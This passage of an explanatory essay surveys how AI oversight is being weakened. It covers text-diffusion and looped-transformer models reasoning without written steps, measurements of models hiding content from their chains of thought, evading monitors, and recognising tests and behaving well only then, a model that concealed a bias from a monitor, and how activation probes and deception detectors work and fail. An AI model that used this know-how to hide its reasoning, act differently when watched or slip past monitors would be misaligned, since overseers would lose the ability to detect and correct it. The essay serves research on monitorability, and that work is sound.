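The fixed part, 11,136, is presumably the pass that reads the prompt. With a more typical 12 to 16 rounds, the higher bound would be about 160,000 to 210,000, or 8 to 10 times that of Gemma 4. All these figures are somewhat inflated because the program counts a sorting operation that only makes the mixture-of-experts layers run faster.

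Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already argued that the intermediate states of text diffusion models should count as readable, and ranked them second of their six examples. In typical training, the model receives human text with some tokens scrambled and has to restore it in a single round, so it learns to make each round's output resemble human writing. They warn that this argument depends on training one round at a time. If training ran several rounds before comparing the result with human text, it would also shape the intermediate states to be useful to later rounds.

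DiffusionGemma's first stage of training fits this description fairly well. The model receives self-conditioning vectors from an earlier pass, but in the usual method, which *Denoising Hierarchical Representations* (2026) describes, training does not backpropagate through that pass. The second stage is less reassuring because the model generates complete sequences of rounds, and training rewards good results while teaching it to finish in fewer rounds. This could encourage intermediate states that help the model finish sooner, whether or not people can read them. We therefore cannot tell from the training history alone which bound is right.

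### Testing whether the vectors are readable

Engels and colleagues first tested whether the model needs anything from its vectors beyond a short list of likely tokens. At every position and in every round, they kept the probabilities of the leading tokens and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose the model gives "8" a probability of 0.70, "9" 0.25, "12" 0.04, and everything else a combined 0.01. With a threshold of 0.03, the first three probabilities stay the same and the other tokens share the 0.01 equally. The researchers then calculated the self-conditioning vector from these simplified probabilities.

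Keeping only the eight most likely tokens at each position was enough to match the original model's performance on tests of coding, competition maths and graduate-level science. Keeping only tokens with a probability of at least 0.03, which leaves at most 33 per position, was also enough. The model's usual performance therefore doesn't depend on intricate patterns among thousands of unlikely tokens. These results measure average scores, so they are less informative about rare cases. Both methods also left the exact probabilities of the leading tokens intact, and a model could in principle encode information in small differences between them.

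A short list helps an overseer only if the tokens on it make sense. To check this, the team ran the model on 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and compared the leading tokens in each round with the finished text. They counted a token as explained if it matched, or was similar in meaning to, a final token at the same position or up to ten places away.

With the 0.03 threshold, more than 85 percent of tokens were explained even in the first rounds. Chance would not produce this rate, because only about 1,000 of the 262,000 tokens could qualify at any position, although common words would qualify more often than rare ones. The rule that kept eight tokens left many more unexplained. Late in the process, the model often gives one token nearly all the probability, so the other seven are close to arbitrary. Engels and colleagues think these may be noise but cannot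 rule out that they carry hidden reasoning.

This test counts a token as readable if it resembles the finished text. It shows that most intermediate tokens are early guesses at that text, which is reassuring, but an overseer would care most about the tokens that aren't. In *how transparent is diffusiongemma and why it matters*, a summary of the study, the researchers note that these tokens may still be understandable, either as guesses at a different wording or as intermediate results.

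Finally, they ran the public part of OpenAI's monitorability suite on DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4, and found that a monitor could learn about as much from either model's finished text. This was true even though DiffusionGemma's reasoning was shorter, which usually makes a model harder to monitor.

But six of the 12 datasets allowed no comparison. On five, at least one model did not respond enough to the change in its input, and on the sixth, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved. The six include the test for deliberate failure and the only test for lying about having completed a task. The responses also spanned many canvases. Only finished text passes from one canvas to the next, so much of the reasoning passed through readable text, as it would in an ordinary model. The researchers acknowledge that monitoring may work less well for reasoning that fits within one canvas.

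### Readable states, unclear reasoning

Engels and colleagues say a model has variable transparency if people can understand snapshots of its computation, and algorithmic transparency if they can use those snapshots to work out how it reached its answer. The experiments on the vectors concern variable transparency. The researchers studied algorithmic transparency by following individual responses round by round.

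DiffusionGemma was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told to give the answer before the reasoning. By the fourth round, its leading answer was 9. Over the next three rounds, it filled in, further down the canvas, the square roots of the two limits and changed the answer to 8, which is correct. An ordinary language model cannot go back and change its first word. Someone who saw only the finished text could not tell whether the reasoning had produced the answer or merely justified it.

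One round before the answer became 9, the model's predictions at each position mixed two versions of the response. One version began with a two-digit answer, most likely 12. The other began with a single digit, so all the later words came one position earlier. A list of likely tokens can therefore contain every word from both versions without showing which words belong together.

In another task, the model had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and replace any final digit 3 with the word "Gold". When it succeeded, it often wrote the 3, used it to calculate later terms, and only then replaced it. The 3 was necessary for the calculation but doesn't appear in the finished text, so only someone who looked at the intermediate states would see it.

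Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, measured how far the model departs from left-to-right order. They recorded when the software first accepted a token at each position in 600 responses. On a scale where 1 means strictly left to right and 0 means no relation to position, the average was between 0.43 and 0.60 for most types of task and about zero for structured data. In 380 of the responses, the software withdrew at least one token it had accepted. These revisions are useful because, according to *RES* (2026), freezing tokens once the software accepts them makes results deteriorate faster as the limit on uncertainty is relaxed.

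Engels and colleagues conclude that DiffusionGemma is not significantly less transparent than Gemma 4 overall, but that it has less algorithmic transparency. The technical report cites their study and one by Asaria and colleagues as evidence that the model preserves its "algorithmic transparency". This overstates the findings, which support only the claim that the model preserves variable transparency.

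### Whether the boundary view survives

The predictions behind DiffusionGemma's vectors reveal things that the finished text leaves out, such as the missing 3. The view that people can inspect only a model's output tokens is therefore wrong about DiffusionGemma, if taken literally. Tokens can also be uninformative, since most of those in an early draft are random.

A defender of the boundary could reply that the vectors are readable only because the model builds them from probabilities over tokens, whose meanings it learned from human writing. On this view, the vectors are still a form of language, though less precise than ordinary text.

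*Loopholing All the Way* (2026) describes models that pass on the final layer's vector without first turning it into token probabilities. One of them solved 91.0 percent of hard Sudoku puzzles, compared with 58.4 percent for a similar model that passed on only tokens. Its vectors have the same role as DiffusionGemma's, but nothing in the calculation ties them to words. Engels and colleagues also warn that their results depend on DiffusionGemma's architecture and training.

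The defence therefore works, but it changes the claim. Oversight would rest on readable bottlenecks, which are points the computation must pass through and whose content people can understand. Tokens in plain English are the most familiar example. This is a better principle than one based on tokens alone, because it includes DiffusionGemma's vectors if they are readable and excludes tokens that form a private code. Sheffield and colleagues discuss an alternative definition that would do the reverse, assigning high depth to text diffusion models and low depth to models that reason in discrete tokens with no meaning in human language.

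The drawback is that nobody can find the line by looking at a model's design. Someone has to test the intermediate states first, and the results are a matter of degree, while the depth calculation requires a yes-or-no answer. If a tenth of the leading tokens in early rounds remain unexplained, neither 23,571 nor 608,016 accurately describes the model's hidden reasoning.

The lower figure is also useful to an overseer only if someone examines the intermediate states. Engels and colleagues point out that a monitor would need the predictions from every round, which would make its prompts much longer and more expensive. A company that saves only the finished text should use the higher figure, because it has no record of the intermediate states.

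DiffusionGemma has one boundary that doesn't depend on these experiments, at the end of each canvas. The model starts the next canvas with new noise and blank self-conditioning vectors, and keeps only the finished text. Its unread reasoning can therefore last at most 48 rounds before it has to pass through text, although a developer could raise that limit or fit more reasoning between finished passages by enlarging the canvas.

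## GPT-6 Astra and the growth of reasoning inside a single step

A developer can also add hidden rounds of computation to an ordinary language model by running its layers several times before it generates each token. Researchers call this design a looped transformer, or "recurrent depth". In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used it in GPT-6 Astra, which can solve much harder problems without written reasoning than earlier models could. Avoiding looped designs would keep more of the reasoning in the text if looping explains that ability, but it wouldn't be enough if the ability comes from better training.

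### Running the same layers again

An ordinary transformer sends a vector once through a stack of different layers. A looped transformer has a block of k layers, F, and sends the vector through it L times:

h₁ = F(h₀), h₂ = F(h₁), …, h_L = F(h_(L−1)) → scores → sampled token

The vector goes through k × L layers of computation, but the model stores weights for only k of them. In the numbered-card puzzle, a 20-layer model can make 20 moves before it has to write down its position, or 60 if it loops three times.

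Sixty separate layers can still do more than 20 layers used three times, because each layer can learn a different operation and store different facts. Looping suits tasks that repeat one kind of step. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi et al., 2025) found that k layers looped L times perform almost as well as an ordinary model with k × L layers on many reasoning tasks.

Looping appeals to companies, according to Hashim, because it gets more performance from a smaller, cheaper model. It mainly saves memory, since the computer still has to run every loop. The idea dates from the Universal Transformer of 2018, and recent open models that use it include Nanbeige4.2-3B and ByteDance's Ouro. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 lists these in *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, its translation of an article by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka.

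For oversight, the limit on the number of loops matters more than looping itself. Two loops double the hidden computation for each token, which an ordinary model could match with twice as many layers. Other looped models have no such fixed limit. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025) describes a 3.5-billion-parameter model trained with a randomly varying number of loops, so its operator can choose more loops for a harder problem. If a model controlled when it stopped looping, and nothing limited it, it might complete a long plan before outputting its first token. Difficult reasoning would then no longer have to pass through the text, and Korbak and colleagues' main argument for reading the text would fail.

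Sheffield and colleagues describe a variant in which early loops can read what late loops stored. A low limit on the number of loops doesn't help in this variant, because the hidden path gets longer with every token even if the model loops only twice.

### The dispute of September 2026

*The Information* published its report on 1 September, two days before Astra's release, and cited an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. As Hashim recounts, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responded that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) wrote that OpenAI was about to cross a "redline".

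Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied the next day. He said the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's 2023 model, and did not deny that Astra uses looping. According to the Chinese translation in IT之家's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026), he wanted to keep confused reporting from starting a race towards models that nobody can monitor. He also said chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture.

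A doubling of depth is about what we would expect without any looping. Astra came out three and a half years after GPT-4, and at the 22 percent a year that Sheffield and colleagues projected, depth would have grown by a factor of about two:

1.22^3.5 ≈ 2.0

On this measure, Astra roughly matches an ordinary model of its generation. If Pachocki counted the longest path from one token to the next, his figure also rules out the variant in which the path grows with the text. However, outsiders can't check the figure because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's design.

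Pachocki's reply did not fully reassure Greenblatt. Hashim says some researchers think any step that weakens monitoring, however small, amounts to "crossing the Rubicon". They want a norm that companies never give up monitorability for performance.

This norm would forbid a model that runs 30 layers twice but allow one with 60 separate layers, although both have the same depth. Supporters could reply that a company can add loops to a working looped model without storing more weights, while every extra layer takes up memory. A complete ban is also easier to enforce than a limit, because everyone can tell when a company has broken it. These are good reasons for a convention, but they do not show that a model with two loops differs in kind from a model with one.

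Raschka doubts that looping had much to do with the change in Astra's reasoning. According to 机器之心's summary of *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026), he argues that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write out less reasoning. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80 percent more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concluded that Sol was less interpretable.

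The comparison with Luna is weaker than it looks. OpenAI found earlier that small models reasoning at length are easier to monitor, so Sol may well be harder to monitor than Luna. Even if Raschka correctly explains why the text is shorter, a shorter text usually gives an overseer less evidence.

Tomek Korbak, lead author on the 2025 monitorability paper, was working at OpenAI when Astra came out. He attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture or any direct training pressure on the chain of thought. This explanation did not make him less worried. "CoT monitoring is a core part of our misalignment safety strategy", he wrote in a post quoted by The Stack, adding that it had no good substitute.

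Korbak and Greenblatt therefore disagreed less about the danger than about its source. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that people on opposite sides of the argument co-wrote the 2025 paper, in which they asked developers to measure monitorability and report the results.

### What OpenAI measured in Astra

OpenAI did report results, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). They show that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor.

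The most striking change was in CoT controllability. For chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, the rates were:

| Model | Chains that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Short chains are easier for models to control, and Astra tends to reason more briefly than Sol, so an overall average could have overstated the difference between them. Among chains of similar length, Astra still followed the instruction nearly four times as often as Sol.

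The result also undoes much of the reassurance from OpenAI's study of March 2026. The low scores in that study lasted about six months.

Even when nobody asks Astra to hide anything, its chain of thought is also less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, partly because it uses fewer tokens to do the same work. On some of OpenAI's tests, though, a monitor that read only the reasoning did about as well as before. Monitors that read only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on earlier models. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model sometimes succeeded, mostly on tasks that required little reasoning.

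Tasks that required written reasoning still left traces in the text. OpenAI asked Astra to solve a maths problem secretly while working on something else. A monitor that checked both the reasoning and the actions for irrelevant maths detected the secret work every time. OpenAI also found no evidence of steganographic reasoning, in which a model hides its real working inside text about something else, and infers that the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning (*Safety overview*, 2026).

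Korbak and colleagues' argument implies this prediction, and Astra passed the test. But the test was favourable because the monitor was told what kind of task to look for, and a long calculation leaves out-of-place numbers in the text. The result also has little bearing on tasks such as planting a security hole in a program, where only a short part of the reasoning needs to stay hidden.

OpenAI's overview says that the findings underscore the need for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

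### How much Astra can do without writing

Whether a harmful step can stay hidden depends partly on how capable a model is without a written chain of thought (its no-CoT capability). UK AISI measures this with maths problems and expresses the result as a time horizon. A horizon of 30 minutes means the model solves about half of the problems that take a capable person 30 minutes.

AISI's pre-release estimate for Astra was 30 minutes, well above the trend for earlier OpenAI models. The system card includes AISI's warning that contamination may have inflated the figure. If the problems or close copies were in Astra's training data, the model could have remembered some answers instead of working them out. AISI also had little time for testing and could not complete its evaluations of Astra as an agent, so the estimate covers only maths.

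In December, AISI published a larger report on several models. It found that Astra could solve problems that take a strong maths-competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested before it. These figures come from *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, which notes that both times are estimates of difficulty.

An independent group tried a wider range of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports results on 37 benchmarks, including science questions, logic puzzles, programming and chess. The researchers told the model to give its answer as the very first token and set its reasoning effort to low, and it produced no reasoning tokens. They then fitted a curve to the 31 benchmarks with short answers. Such a curve has this form, where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and s describes how quickly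 success falls as tasks get longer:

Probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

When t equals h, the probability is one half. The difficulty was that Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of the benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. With so few failures on the longer tasks, there was little to show where the curve should fall. The result therefore depended heavily on how the researchers dealt with the missing difficult tasks:

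| Method | Astra's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use the 31 benchmarks as they are | 2.5 hours |
| Leave out the benchmarks that Astra has mastered | 9.2 minutes |
| Add ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours, and assume Astra scores zero | 18.7 minutes |

A reader objected that the researchers had no evidence for the zeros. The researchers replied that Astra already does badly on some much shorter puzzles, so it would be surprising if it could solve problems that take a person 32 hours. Adding just three hypothetical benchmarks, the shortest at 32 hours, would lower the median estimate to about an hour. The researchers judge that the horizon is between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. That agrees with AISI, although public benchmarks can leak into training data too.

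By the same method, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3.0 minutes, but the uncertainty ran from under a minute to about an hour. The two ranges overlap, so the horizons alone don't prove that Astra is far ahead. The individual scores are more convincing. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and on some the difference was enormous:

| Benchmark, answered without reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
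|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder pattern puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (a number puzzle) | 3% | 15% |

In the lookup task, which resembles the card puzzle, Astra followed chains of up to ten steps without an error. The researchers report especially large gains in serial reasoning, where each step depends on the last. Looping should help with this kind of task, but so should training a model to use its existing layers more efficiently, so we can't tell from this pattern which one was responsible. Astra is still poor at Sudoku and KenKen without written working. These puzzles usually require a solver to try a number, find a contradiction and go back.

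Adding meaningless text to the prompt raised some scores further. With 500 counting tokens, Astra's score on competition maths rose by 12.4 percentage points. But on one test of strategic reasoning, ten such tokens lowered its score by 14.2 points.

Few people expected such results so soon. *Think Fast*, the earlier paper that introduced these benchmarks, projected from models released up to April 2026 that the horizon would exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

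### What a horizon of 30 minutes means

Human time measures how difficult a problem is for people, which is only loosely related to the number of dependent steps a model needs. People are slow at arithmetic and spend time on dead ends, while a model may recognise the type of problem and go almost straight to the answer. It can also try many possibilities in parallel. A horizon of 30 minutes therefore does not mean that Astra can plan for 30 minutes without producing tokens.

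Half the time is also a low standard of reliability. On the curve with the imaginary benchmarks, s is about 0.55. The time at which Astra succeeds 80 percent of the time is then only a minute and a half. But the same shallow curve gives it about a 22 percent chance on a task that takes a person three hours:

1 / (1 + (180/18.7)^0.554) ≈ 0.22

The second number depends on imaginary data and should not be taken literally, but an overseer still has reason to care about that end of the curve. While a company that wants dependable work needs the model to succeed nearly every time, an overseer worried about rare misconduct needs to know what the model can do occasionally.

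One reader of the estimate thought that a few minutes of silent planning would be enough for a model to consider whether to look for an escape route, and that it could repeat such planning any number of times during a long task. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes would not be enough for ambitious long-term plans if companies used good monitors.

The transformer architecture supports the second reader on one point. A model cannot join many short periods of silent reasoning into one long period, because a conclusion it reaches only at the top layer can return to the bottom layer only as a token. This protection also holds for a looped model, as long as its early loops cannot read what its late loops stored.

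### AISI's trend report

Astra might have been an exception, so it matters whether other models show the same changes. In May 2026, UK AISI predicted that the foundations of oversight would erode unless developers intervened, and it has since tracked them in its pre-release tests of new models. In its report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published on 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than the team had anticipated.

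One of these properties is that models have difficulty controlling their reasoning. AISI told models to leave specified content out of their chains of thought. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, and the report gives no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

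Controllability has improved across recent models, so something peculiar to Astra is less likely to explain the growth. Astra's no-CoT capability, however, is far above that of every model AISI had tested before it. The two abilities may well have separate causes.

AISI still finds monitors useful, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls oversight "ever more critical" because developers can't yet guarantee that their agents will behave as intended.

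### Perplexity and OpenAI's November study

In September, Pachocki had promised to explain the causes of declining monitorability other than architecture. OpenAI published the explanation on 10 November in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), with Pachocki as the last named author. The study examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on text written by other models affect no-CoT capability and controllability.

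The researchers found that no-CoT reasoning improves when the base model has lower perplexity and with some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that together they indicate that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

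In March, more reinforcement learning was associated with lower controllability, but the newer finding is that it can raise controllability. Both findings may hold, since the effect could depend on what the training rewards. Either way, a developer can no longer count on reinforcement learning to keep controllability low.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, consists mostly of reducing it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We look up the probability that the model gave to each word before seeing it, take the negative logarithm of each, and average them:

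Log-perplexity = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

Suppose the model gave "really" a probability of 0.1, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.05. The three terms are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.00, and their average is 2.0. Perplexity is e^2.0, or about 7.4, so the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among about seven equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

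Better prediction should bring more silent reasoning, because human writing is full of results without the working that produced them. A chess column may print only the winning move, and an engineer's report may give only the load a beam can bear. To predict the next token in such a text, a model has to do some of the missing work within its forward passes. A model that predicts more accurately must be able to do more of this work, even if nobody trained it to conceal anything.

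In November, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) published OpenAI's own measurements of perplexity and proposed it as a shared measure of progress for the industry. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. Perplexity began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and it improved enormously from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2.

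If lower perplexity causes silent reasoning, no-CoT capability should have grown slowly until GPT-5.2 and quickly after it. The jump from 6 minutes to 40 in AISI's results fits this prediction. But a looped design introduced in the same period would produce the same jump.

The measurements are open to doubt. Perplexity depends on the test text and on how a model's tokenizer divides text into tokens, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out text to test on, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Comparing models from different companies is even harder. Perplexity measurements also leave out everything that happens after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning that seems to affect controllability.

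### Whether scale alone is enough

OpenAI's conclusion suggests that if scale alone lets a model do more of its reasoning internally, the token output boundary will offer less protection as models grow, even if no company changes its architecture.

Evidence from outside OpenAI supports part of this. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects data showing that models with lower perplexity consistently do better without written reasoning. The check covers 25 open-weight models, according to *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (Barlark, 2026), a summary written by an AI model. The summary also gives an estimate of 25 minutes, with a range of 15 to 50, for the time horizon of an unreleased OpenAI model. If the trend holds, models will be able to do hour-long tasks without visible reasoning by 2027.

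A correlation across models does not fully isolate the effect of scale, because larger models usually have more layers as well as lower perplexity. But depth grows slowly with size. If it grows with the fourth root of the number of active parameters, as Sheffield and colleagues found, a developer needs 16 times as many parameters to double it. Most of the gain probably comes from models making better use of the layers they have.

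Astra is a poor example of what scale alone does. When draganover fitted a line to the models before Astra, Astra came out about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra came out about 8 above it on another. OpenAI's own fit included Astra, which pulls the line towards it and makes it look ordinary. The exact numbers are uncertain because they come from extending a line fitted to older models to a model that predicts text much better. Still, a gap this large suggests that something besides perplexity contributed.

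Looping is an obvious candidate to explain the excess over the trend, and draganover argues that architecture can add to the gains from lower perplexity. Benchmark contamination and changes in the later stages of training are other candidates. OpenAI's statements do not entirely settle the matter. In September, Pachocki and Korbak attributed the decline to causes other than architecture, while the November study lists some architectural changes among those that improve silent reasoning. Both can be true if Astra's looping had only a small effect, but then something else must explain the excess.

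The inference therefore holds only in part. Scale can move reasoning out of the text without looping, although scale alone probably did not do so in Astra's case. The token output boundary stays in the same place, but the set of tasks that a model can complete without crossing it changes. Neither a ban on looped models nor a pause in perplexity improvements would keep that set fixed, because developers could still scale models under the ban and add loops under the pause.

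Looping differs from scale in that it increases the number of dependent steps a model can take between one token and the next. In an ordinary transformer of a given depth, that number is fixed, and better training can only teach the model to use those steps more efficiently. Any longer chain of dependent steps has to go through the text. Pachocki's factor of two indicates that OpenAI has not raised this limit much so far, yet the difficulty of the problems its models can solve without writing out their reasoning has grown several times over. Earlier models must therefore have used their available steps very inefficiently, and nobody knows how much room for improvement is left.

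## Reading activations directly

Models can now do much more without writing out their reasoning, which gives overseers more reason to look at activations. OpenAI has said that auditing needs to go beyond the chain of thought. Overseers can already inspect some of what happens before a token is output, so the strictest version of the boundary view, which says nobody can, is false. By January 2026, Google had added tools that read activations to live versions of Gemini, and Anthropic has since audited new models with a tool that describes activations in English. It is less clear how much overseers can learn from such tools and how far to trust them.

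### How a linear probe works

The simplest tool is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in an activation vector x by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d + b

flag if σ(score) > τ

Here d is the number of entries in the vector, b is a constant, σ converts any score to a number between 0 and 1, and τ is the threshold. Suppose a vector had three entries, 0.5, −1.0 and 2.0, with weights of 1.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and b = −1. The score would be 0.6 − 0.4 + 1.8 − 1 = 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73. The probe would raise a flag at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

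To find the weights, developers label a collection of texts, run them through the model and save the activations at one layer. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

Loss = −[ℓ · ln p + (1 − ℓ) · ln(1 − p)]

The label ℓ is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one, and p is the probe's output. If p is 0.73, the loss is 0.31 when the text is harmful and 1.31 when it is harmless, so a wrong prediction gives a larger loss. The monitored model does not change. Since it computes the activations anyway, running the probe adds almost no computation.

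A probe can only learn how the examples under one label differ from those under another. If every harmful example was about computers and every harmless one about cooking, it might learn to detect computers rather than harm. Developers therefore include "hard negatives", harmless examples that resemble harmful ones.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate probe can produce mostly false alarms if it looks for something rare. Suppose that one case in 10,000 is bad, and that a probe catches 95 percent of bad cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. In a million cases:

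Bad cases flagged: 95 of 100

Harmless cases flagged: 9,999 of 999,900

Share of flags that are right: 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. Catching every bad case would raise this share only to 0.99 percent. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,500, and developers would need many thousands of harmless examples to measure a rate that low.

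The same arithmetic applies to monitors that read text, but probes take little enough compute to run on everything, so a developer can use one to decide which cases deserve a closer look. If a second monitor with the same error rates checked only the 10,094 flagged cases, it would leave about 90 correct flags and 100 false ones. This assumes that the two monitors' errors are independent, which is optimistic, because both may well get the same confusing cases wrong.

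### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Cybersecurity experts labelled examples of attacks and of harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. When Google chose the thresholds, it weighted false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because real attacks are very rare.

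A basic probe scores every token and takes the average, which fails on long prompts. Google's long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, nearly all harmless code. If a 90-token attack scored +5 per token and everything else scored −0.1, the average would still be about −0.1. Taking the highest running average would find the attack, but in such a long prompt some harmless passage often scores highly too. Google's preferred probe scores each stretch of ten tokens, using learned weights to emphasize the important ones, and takes the highest score.

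| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary coding requests | False alarms, long prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, attacks in long prompts | Missed, attacks over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Google's preferred probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
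| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The preferred probe did nearly as well overall as a language model that read the prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When Google sent the 8 percent of cases in which the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. The base-rate problem remains, because if one request in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1.3 percent of the probe's flags on short requests would be right.

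These probes show that a company can monitor activations at scale. But they are built to detect something already in the prompt in plain words, and Google reads the activations because doing so takes little compute. We can therefore learn little from their success about whether a probe could find a plan that a model never wrote down.

### The shortage of labelled deception

A probe for deception would be more useful for that purpose, and in 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes to detect it. But Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to tell whether such a detector works. Anyone can label a request for malware by reading it, but labeling an answer as strategic deception requires knowing that the model was trying to create a false belief to achieve something.

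Behaviour that looks strategic may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner believes. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have been deliberately concealing its bias, or it may only have learned a habit of harsher wording. A deception detector should arguably respond only to deliberate concealment.

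Researchers have also found it hard to get models to deceive, so many, including Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, have used fictional scenarios that encourage deception. A probe trained or tested on these scenarios may be detecting role-play. In other cases, a prompt may change what the model treats as true, so that a statement that contradicts its earlier answers is still sincere. A probe could do very well on all these examples and still miss real deception.

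Researchers can avoid the problem when they can determine the correct labels by experiment. Ferreira and colleagues could label their examples for latent-reasoning models because they ran each question with and without a hint. No similar experiment reveals whether a model meant to deceive.

One partial solution is to take labels from the chain of thought. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is fairly reliable. Smith and colleagues consider this approach sound for current models but not necessarily for future ones. Probes trained on these labels depend on written reasoning. If the text stops revealing intentions, developers will lose a source of labels for the probes meant to replace reading it, so they have good reason to collect examples while models still write their intentions down.

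### Steering models that recognise tests

Some properties are easier to label because researchers can produce them on demand. One is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers can write two matching prompts, only one of which describes a test, and subtract the activations for the non-test prompt from those for the test prompt. The result is a steering vector, which they can add to the model's activations to strengthen evaluation awareness or subtract to weaken it.

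Anthropic used this method when Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that misalignment appeared at a rate of about 8 percent once Anthropic subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts. But changing activations can have side effects, so researchers still have to show that the new behaviour comes from the model no longer recognising the test.

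Anthropic later used a tool that describes activations, along with probes built from contrasting prompts, to look for evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports a rate of 6.5 percent for awareness that the model did not express in writing and 0.8 percent for awareness that it did. If the first figure is roughly right, someone who read only the text would have missed most of the evaluation awareness.

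### Activation Oracles

A probe answers one fixed question, while an activation verbaliser can give a description in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. They insert an activation v at a placeholder token in the oracle's prompt:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own vector at that position, and ‖h‖ is its length. The formula rescales v to the same length before adding it. The rest of the prompt is an ordinary question, such as whether the text has a positive tone.

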